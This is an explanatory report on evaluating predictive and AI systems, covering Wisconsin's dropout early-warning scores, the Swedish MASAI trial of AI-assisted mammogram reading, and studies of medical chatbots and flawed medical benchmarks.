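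The two models perform similarly because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race, and pupils at the same school tend to have similar prospects. Just five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Ranking schools also allows money to go to smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be assigned to a single pupil. But a struggling pupil in a successful district gets low priority. About 10% of the test pupils were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

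Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same result in a place like New York City. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) summarises research that supports their caution, which found that individual targeting beats aggregate targeting only when the budget is high and inequality is low.

### Reporting on race and the state's response

The news outlet The Markup investigated DEWS in April 2023, and its criticisms included the use of race as an input, poor training for the educators who received the labels, and the stigma some pupils felt. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), a follow-up that September, explained why the uncertain effect on graduation mattered legally. American governments may use race in such decisions only if the use is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout is such an interest,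 but Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, saw a problem if the labels did not prevent it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data where that would serve the purpose, as the Wisconsin study had found it would.

In a statement that PBS Wisconsin read out, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction defended DEWS as a way to use the past to "change course in the present". By September it was considering changes. It then announced in a letter to districts that it was pausing the system and would withdraw the data from 12 October 2023. The reason it gave was that it was exploring tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils, and it did not mention race or the graduation study in the letter. In August 2026 the department still described the system's future on its website as under evaluation.

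### Why the pupils at greatest risk may not benefit most

DEWS ranked pupils by risk, the chance of a bad outcome without extra help. The benefit of help is how much it lowers that chance. If Y(0) is 1 when a pupil would drop out without help, and Y(1) is 1 when the pupil would drop out despite it, then for a pupil with features x

risk = P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

benefit = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x).

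Suppose a school has 100 places on a tutoring programme and two groups of 100 pupils. Each pupil in the first group has a 90% chance of dropping out, which tutoring would lower by 2 percentage points. Each pupil in the second has a 40% chance, which tutoring would lower by 20 points. The school has to choose which pupils to tutor.

| Who gets the places | Dropouts among the 90% group | Dropouts among the 40% group | Total |
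|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Pupils at highest risk | 88 | 40 | 128 |
| Pupils who benefit most | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Ranking students by benefit prevents ten times as many dropouts as ranking them by risk. But if both rankings were scored as predictions of who would drop out without help, the risk ranking would have an AUC of 0.77 and the benefit ranking an AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing.

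Differences like this can arise because a score does not show why someone is at risk. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of a pupil who is likely to leave because the family is moving to another city. Tutoring would do little for that pupil but could do much more for one who is failing mathematics. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) names tutoring and financial support as possible responses to a forecast of poor results, but the forecast alone does not show which one a pupil needs.

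A pupil's risk of dropping out limits how much they can benefit from help. Help cannot lower a 3% chance of dropping out by more than 3 points, so a risk score can at least rule out pupils with little to gain. To choose among the rest, a school would need evidence on how different kinds of pupils respond to help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a project in Johnson County where a model predicts who will return to jail, and researchers study separately whether outreach works best for people at high, medium or low risk. Such evidence requires experiments or careful comparisons, although *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites a 2026 result that learning a good allocation can require less data than estimating how the effect varies between people.

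A school might reasonably help the pupil at 90% anyway, out of a duty to those worst off. Health systems that run care programmes make the more convenient assumption that the neediest patients also benefit most. Ranking people by benefit can also meet resistance. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to give American kidney transplants to the patients who would gain the most years of life. It was dropped partly because the predictions were weak (AUC 0.68) and partly because it would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young.

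In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a score that can accommodate such choices. It combines the values a decision-maker assigns to what would happen with and without the intervention. An ordinary risk score is the special case that ignores what would happen with the intervention. When they applied the method to their own randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, they reached substantively different conclusions about which policies were best.

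### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, Optum's Impact Pro and a commercial tool for predicting dropout.

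"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven objections to systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the label may not match the real goal, and the people scored may differ from those in the training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict, technical adjustments can't remove the causes of performance differences between groups, people can't effectively contest the result, and those who understand the system can game it. Because the paper finds at least partial evidence of every problem in all eight cases it examines, it concludes that such systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers justify them.

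Placing the burden of proof on developers suits the Wisconsin case, because DEWS had run for about a decade before anyone published an estimate of its effect on graduation across the state. The objection about predictability fits less well, because DEWS did sort pupils by risk, even if it was often wrong about individuals. Wang and colleagues also accept that a system that provides opportunities needs less justification than one that imposes burdens, and extra tutoring is mainly an opportunity. Their eight cases show that the problems recur, but not how often the problems outweigh the benefits or whether the alternatives do better.

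Those alternatives include lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and simple published categories. American states used categories to allocate the first Covid-19 vaccines, starting with groups such as health workers and the elderly. People could understand the order, argue about it and work out when their turn was. Ranking schools by expected graduation would also fall outside the definition of predictive optimization, because it doesn't involve decisions about individuals.

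The paper was partly a reply to earlier work in which Kleinberg and co-authors argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to predict rain but doesn't need to know whether umbrellas affect the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. They calculated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations. Wang and colleagues answer that this would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, and that the model does not predict who benefits most from a new joint. The second objection holds, but the first is weaker than it looks because each postponed operation would go to another patient who was less likely to die.

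### When better prediction is worth its cost

Other researchers have tried to calculate what prediction is worth instead of accepting or rejecting it in general. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares better predictions with offering help to more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the comparison to agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They define the prediction-access ratio as

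PAR = (gain from screening more people) / (gain from predicting better),

where the gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. They measure the quality of prediction by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 200 of 1,000 people, can screen 200, and has a model with an R² of 0.25. The results below assume that outcomes and errors follow bell curves, as in the paper's theoretical model.

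| | People screened | R² | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.25 | 87 of 200 |
| Better prediction | 200 | 0.45 | 109 of 200 |
| More screening | 400 | 0.25 | 138 of 200 |

Screening another 200 people finds 51 more of the worst-off, while the better model finds 22 more, a ratio of about 2.4. The agency should therefore pay for more screening unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave one complication to future work, which is that salaries recur every year while much of a model's cost comes at the start.

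In their theory, prediction is a "first and last-mile effort", meaning that small improvements in it help most when the model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can screen about as many people as it wants to find. Most real systems are in between, where a small increase in screening capacity usually helps the agency find more of these people than an equal increase in R² would.

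They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model to predict how long each would stay unemployed. Although the model's R² was only 0.15, screening the 10% with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of those who would be out of work for more than a year, almost three times as many as random selection would find. Weak predictions can therefore be valuable, which is a reason not to dismiss them just because social outcomes are hard to forecast. But finding three quarters of the long-term unemployed would have required screening about 40% of all jobseekers, although only 15% became long-term unemployed.

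Using a much simpler model, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, reduced the share found by just 1% to 8%. An agency could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people, and its caseworkers could explain the result to a jobseeker.

These calculations count a person as a success once the agency has found them. They assume that effective help exists and that screening someone who does not need it does no harm. Neither assumption is safe in Wisconsin, where some pupils found the label stigmatising and its effect on graduation is uncertain. Perdomo (2023) also describes a third way to improve results, making the help more effective. If a programme raised graduation by 10 points instead of 5, it would produce twice as many extra graduates from the same list of pupils.

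## Mammogram reading by AI, tested in a randomised trial

Breast screening has a set procedure for acting on a result, whereas Wisconsin's schools received dropout scores with little guidance on what to do next. If radiologists see something suspicious on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), they recall the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy, and doctors treat any cancer they confirm. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. But fewer than one in 100 mammograms leads to a cancer diagnosis, and many countries are short of radiologists. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers.

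### What a test on old mammograms measures

In a retrospective test, researchers run the AI on stored mammograms from women whose later medical history they know. A mammogram counts as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer soon after it or during follow-up. Biopsies are reliable, but a woman usually had one only because the original radiologists recalled her or because she later noticed symptoms. A mammogram that shows a visible cancer therefore counts as negative if nobody found the cancer during follow-up.

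Suppose 10,000 women attend screening. Radiologists find 60 cancers, another 20 are diagnosed within two years, and 20 more are visible on the images but remain undiagnosed. An AI flags 54 of the first group, 9 of the second and 10 of the third. Its measured sensitivity is 63 out of 80, or 79%, against 75% for the radiologists. If all 100 cancers are included, the figures are 73% and 60%, so the measured sensitivities understate the AI's advantage. Longer follow-up would reveal more of the hidden cancers, but it would also count as misses some cancers that started growing after the mammogram.

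The first two detection rates in this example are realistic. Earlier studies of the AI used in MASAI found that its top risk category, meant to hold about a tenth of all mammograms, contained 87% to 90% of the cancers radiologists had found, but only 45% of interval cancers (those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening). *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the MASAI version with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version put 93.5% of radiologist-detected cancers in the top category, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%).

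Many tests also use image sets with a far higher share of cancers than a screening clinic would see. If an AI detected 85% of cancers and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy women, about 94% of its flags would be correct if half the women had cancer, but only about 9% if six in 1,000 did. Radiologists may also read differently in a laboratory, where their answers don't affect anyone's care. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI had a higher AUC than radiologists in laboratory reading studies (0.87 against 0.81), but the two performed about equally when researchers compared AI with the original readings of consecutive screening patients.

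*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) used old mammograms to forecast a result closer to patients' health. For 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden, two radiologists re-examined each woman's previous mammogram and judged 61% of the cancers invisible on it. In 83 cases, the cancer was visible in hindsight, and the AI had given the mammogram its top score and marked the right spot. AI could therefore have prevented up to 19.3% of the interval cancers (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 23.4%).

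This was a theoretical maximum. Radiologists might have ignored a correct mark, and the reviewers knew that every woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see. If the AI had flagged only the riskiest 1% of mammograms instead of 10%, the possible reduction would have been 4.7%.

### Why finding more cancers may not save lives

Finding a cancer early helps if earlier treatment changes the course of the disease. But some tumours grow so slowly that the woman would never have noticed them. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The biopsy result is correct, but the woman goes through treatment that cannot benefit her. Doctors usually cannot tell which patients have been overdiagnosed.

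Researchers disagree widely about how common overdiagnosis is. A British study put it at about 3.7% of cancers found by screening (Allegretto, *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*), while a Danish team estimated one third (AuntMinnie, *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening*, 2017). Both figures are averages, and the share could be higher among the extra cancers that a more sensitive method finds.

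Results from earlier technologies are a reason for caution. After American clinics adopted older detection software, they found 34% more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but the increase was not statistically significant. They found no more invasive cancers, and false positives rose. Tomosynthesis, a form of 3D mammography, finds more cancers, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

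A trial could avoid the problem by counting deaths from breast cancer, but these are so rare among screened women that it would need a huge number of participants and many years of follow-up. Researchers therefore use a surrogate outcome, an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the final one. Interval cancers are a better surrogate than detection because most are found through symptoms, so few are overdiagnosed. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found by screening.

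A fall in interval cancers does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If screening found a cancer a year earlier but treatment worked no better, there would be one fewer interval cancer and the same number of deaths. The number of interval cancers also depends on how women discover their cancers. Farber, Houssami and Bell discuss a rise in interval cancers when Australia's screening programme switched from film to digital mammography. They note that about 10% of women aged 40 to 74 report attending private screening, which could add to the apparent number of interval cancers if those women also attend the public programme.

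### How the Swedish trial worked

Women at four sites in southwest Sweden learned about MASAI from their screening invitations and could opt out, but only 127 of the first 80,160 did. After each woman's mammogram, the system that stores the images randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first's assessment.

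In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. They made the final decision on every recall, although they had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong.

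Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, as they explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should recall fewer healthy women, and they should look harder at high-scoring mammograms. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. Radiologists therefore couldn't choose a group, but they knew which one they were reading.

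### More cancers from fewer readings

The first report, in 2023, was a safety check on 80,033 women. The researchers would have considered stopping the trial if relying on a single radiologist had cut detection to three cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5; p = 0.052). As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out, this difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

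Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results for everyone enrolled.

| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
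| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so almost all the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in that group. In the 2023 report, Lång and colleagues estimated that a similar reduction among the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist, reading 50 mammograms an hour, 4.6 months of work.

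The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But tumours that would never have caused trouble can also fit that description, and 32 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were luminal A, generally the slowest-growing type. The in situ cancers are better evidence of benefit, since the AI group had 12 more of the highest grade and no more of the lowest, which is the most likely to be harmless.

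### Fewer interval cancers, but not by a clear margin

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate after two years of follow-up. In January, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

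MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a result worse than standard care by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, or about 19 more in a group this size, because they thought some loss might be acceptable in return for the saved work. The trial met its goal because the upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, was just inside the margin, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

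A trade report by Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancer, but the p-value of 0.41 does not support that description. To have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction at these rates, a trial would need well over half a million women in each group.

Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5% (p = 0.031). The trial calculated it as detected cancers divided by detected and interval cancers together:

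338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%, against 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one. If AI had found the same additional cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore reflects the increase in detection already reported in 2025.

Per 1,000 women, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers than those without it, and 0.2 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Without AI, the other 1.2 might have been found at a later screening, caused symptoms years afterwards, or never caused any. The next round of screening could help distinguish these possibilities, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly led to earlier diagnoses.

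The more dangerous interval cancers were also less common in the AI group. That group had 38 interval cancers larger than two centimetres, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of types other than luminal A, compared with 59. These differences suggest a benefit, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive results, not hypothesis tests.

The 2021 forecast also helps explain why MASAI could not measure deaths. Of the 429 women with interval cancer in that study, 8% had died of it or had cancer that had spread to distant organs by the end of follow-up. At that rate, preventing 11 interval cancers would spare about one woman in the whole AI group from either outcome. The total benefit could be larger, since some cancers found early would otherwise have been more advanced when caught at the next screening.

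### What critics and the researchers say

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science for *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Many critics would accept it as a main outcome. *AI for reading screening mammograms*, which urges caution about the technology, argues that trials should count interval cancers and large or advanced ones instead of using total detection as their main measure. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that offers MRI scans to women whose mammograms look clear but have a high AI score. Its outcome will combine interval cancers with any invasive tumour over 15 millimetres or cancer in the lymph nodes, so that it also includes dangerous cancers found late at a screening visit.

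Other criticism concerns where the results apply. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, praised its size and realism in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). But he noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and that it collected no data on race or ethnicity.

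Lång and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits in 2023. They expected differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists. The readers' experience is therefore an important limit, because only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. A clinic with less experienced staff might lose more by giving up the second reader.

### Less favourable results elsewhere

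*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI multiplied cancer detection by only 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The pooled ratio for all three studies was 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but the review advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

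The Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI as an additional check after the normal readings. The AI flagged 1,345 more mammograms, from which senior readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. That is one cancer for every 122 flags, though most flags took the readers under a minute to check. The readers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not taken into account.

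British researchers working with Google found that a large retrospective gain from AI mostly disappeared once people reviewed its decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that using AI as the second reader would raise detection by 18% to 20% before arbitration, in which further readers settle disputed cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 real cases. The final results were non-inferior to those of two human readers.

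The arbitrators had removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer, according to *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026). Most of these cancers had been missed by the original readers and diagnosed later. Because the images were old, nobody could call the women back to see whether further tests would have found the cancer at the time.

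England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million over three years.

### How well the old images predicted the trial

The AI sorted mammograms in the trial about as well as it had in retrospective tests. In the 2023 analysis, 208 of the 244 cancers found with AI, or 85%, had the top score, compared with 87% to 90% in earlier studies, although 7% of mammograms received that score instead of the intended 10%. The comparison slightly favours the AI because two radiologists read the high-scoring mammograms and only one read the rest, so cancers with low scores were easier to miss.

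The forecast for interval cancers is harder to judge. The observed 12% reduction is below the 19.3% maximum, but the trial's confidence interval includes both 19.3% and no reduction. The forecast also did not account for the loss of a second reader. An older meta-analysis suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so AI had to make up for that difference before it could improve on standard care.

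No one could have predicted from the AI's retrospective accuracy how radiologists would respond to it. In MASAI they saw the AI's score while reading and found more cancers, but in the British study arbitrators rejected many of its correct warnings. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* adds that simulations on old data can underestimate how often people and AI will disagree, and so how much work arbitration will take.

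Several features of breast screening help retrospective results carry over to practice. A mammogram is complete before anyone reads it, so doctors' suspicions cannot influence the AI's input as they did with sepsis alerts. Sweden's cancer registry also records cancers in women whom radiologists did not recall, so researchers can count many of the missed cancers. The earlier studies of Transpara used large screening populations similar to the one in the trial. Doctors also already had an effective treatment for the cancers that the AI helped them find.

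Even so, an AI's error rates can change in a new clinic. The British team ran Google's system on 9,266 live cases in London, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the new images differed from the historical ones. They adjusted its threshold during the study, but its recall rate remained higher, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

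## Medical chatbots, from exam questions to real users

Radiologists have years of training to help them weigh an AI's marks on a mammogram. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually has no medical training, and has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but these exams don't test how well users make those decisions. Each question supplies all the relevant facts, and the model only has to pick an answer.

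### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots helped 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom judge ten medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed whether the best response to each was self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

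The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models released in spring 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each group completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

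| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: mentioned by the chatbot in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right level of care: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right level of care: participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

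Participants with chatbots were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and its odds of success were 1.76 times those of participants with chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the level of care people chose. About 43% of those choices were right, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

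The study's best-known result, the drop from 95% to 34%, concerns naming conditions. A patient's health depends more directly on seeking the right level of care, where accuracy fell less, from an average of 56% for the models alone to about 43% for participants using them. Even a participant who gave the chatbot every detail and followed its advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care about 44% of the time.

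The participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 each for imagining a case from a written description. Real patients can feel where the pain is and have more reason to persist with questions, but they may also be frightened or in a hurry.

### What people left out and what they ignored

Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in seven of those.

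Two participants with the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room. It advised the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. Doctors ask about such details because patients may not know that they matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions don't test history-taking, because their writers have already selected and ordered the facts.

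Participants also failed to use correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Doctors can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with an LLM did only marginally better on diagnosis problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

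### Whether exams or simulated patients predicted the result

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have produced the same results. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing-exam questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did using the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it answered that scenario correctly.

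For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57%, both much more often than the real participants did. Their results also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

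Simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing the level of care, real participants did about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results showed no relationship. But each comparison used only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough that a moderate relationship could exist. The evidence that simulated patients overstate a chatbot's performance is stronger than the evidence that they cannot predict where it will fail.

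### Tests of newer models

Companies have since replaced all three models with more capable ones. In January 2026, Ramaswamy and co-authors tested ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), they used 60 scenarios, each with 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race and gender. In 51.6% of emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that in one asthma case, the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It also tended to suggest less urgent care when users, or friends or relatives they mentioned, played down the symptoms.

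Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test itself caused many of these failures. Ramaswamy's team had told the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma emergency to five newer models 25 times in each format.

| Model | Right answer, forced to choose a letter | Right answer, in its own words |
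|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three models recommended emergency care when they could write freely, but usually chose a less urgent option when the question was multiple choice. A patient would have read the free text, so their multiple-choice scores were a very poor measure of the advice a patient would get.

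The newer models still made errors, though. Across all 17 of the researchers' scenarios, the models were correct about 70% of the time when they received messages like those a patient might write, compared with 64% in the exam format. When the researchers used Ramaswamy's exact prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of a diabetic emergency. Loosening the format of those prompts improved some models and made others worse. The researchers could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general models instead. Two of those models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers.

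Both studies used messages written by researchers, so they do not show whether people would now describe their symptoms better or follow the advice more often. A study of a Google chatbot did involve patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors monitoring the conversations never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, although they stepped in to correct or add something in up to six. A chatbot that interviews patients could draw out symptoms they would not think to mention. But the study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company, so it cannot show that patients were better off.

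### Reference answers written by older models

Some medical benchmarks are unreliable even as tests of a model on its own, because their labels are wrong. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's case report and calculate a standard medical score, such as one for bleeding risk. It has 11,000 questions covering 55 kinds of score. Doctors would have needed a very long time to write that many answers by hand, so GPT-3.5 matched case reports to scores, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and scripts did the arithmetic.

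Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each label five times against the case report and the published scoring rules, and flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) in which at least four checks found a clinically significant error. A doctor reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with Gemini on all seven. The researchers then had Gemini recalculate the answers without seeing the original labels. At least 286 of the original labels (27.3%) either differed from the new answer by more than the benchmark's tolerance, usually 5%, or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the case report.

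If all 286 labels were wrong, a model that did every calculation correctly would score about 73%. A model that misread case reports the way GPT-4 did could score higher.

Three doctors checked the new labels by working out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly. The new label matched the doctors' answer in 37 cases and the old one in 10. These were the most disputed questions, so the old labels are right much more often than that overall. The new labels were still wrong for 13 of the 50, which is a reason to keep doctors involved in checking them.

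Wrong labels also do harm when developers train on them. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for matching the label, to train one model on the original labels and another on the recalculated ones. The first scored 62.6% on the test and the second 71.4%. Gemini had recalculated both the training and the test labels, so the second model may have scored higher partly because it learned patterns particular to Gemini's labels. Still, changing the training labels raised the score by almost nine points, which is enough to change a developer's view of which training method works.

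### X-ray questions answered without the X-ray

Even when every label is correct, a score can also mislead if a model can find the answers without the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

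That model had trained on more than 500,000 questions from the same benchmark, so its result shows a fault in the benchmark but not how other models get their scores. Asadi and colleagues therefore gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six other benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they kept the most on medical benchmarks.

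Luck explains some of that. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical images, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scored 80% with the images would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing. But luck cannot explain the whole result. On a five-choice microscopy benchmark, where guessing would score about 20%, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 62% with them. The text therefore raised its score about 24 points above guessing, more than the 18 points the images added.

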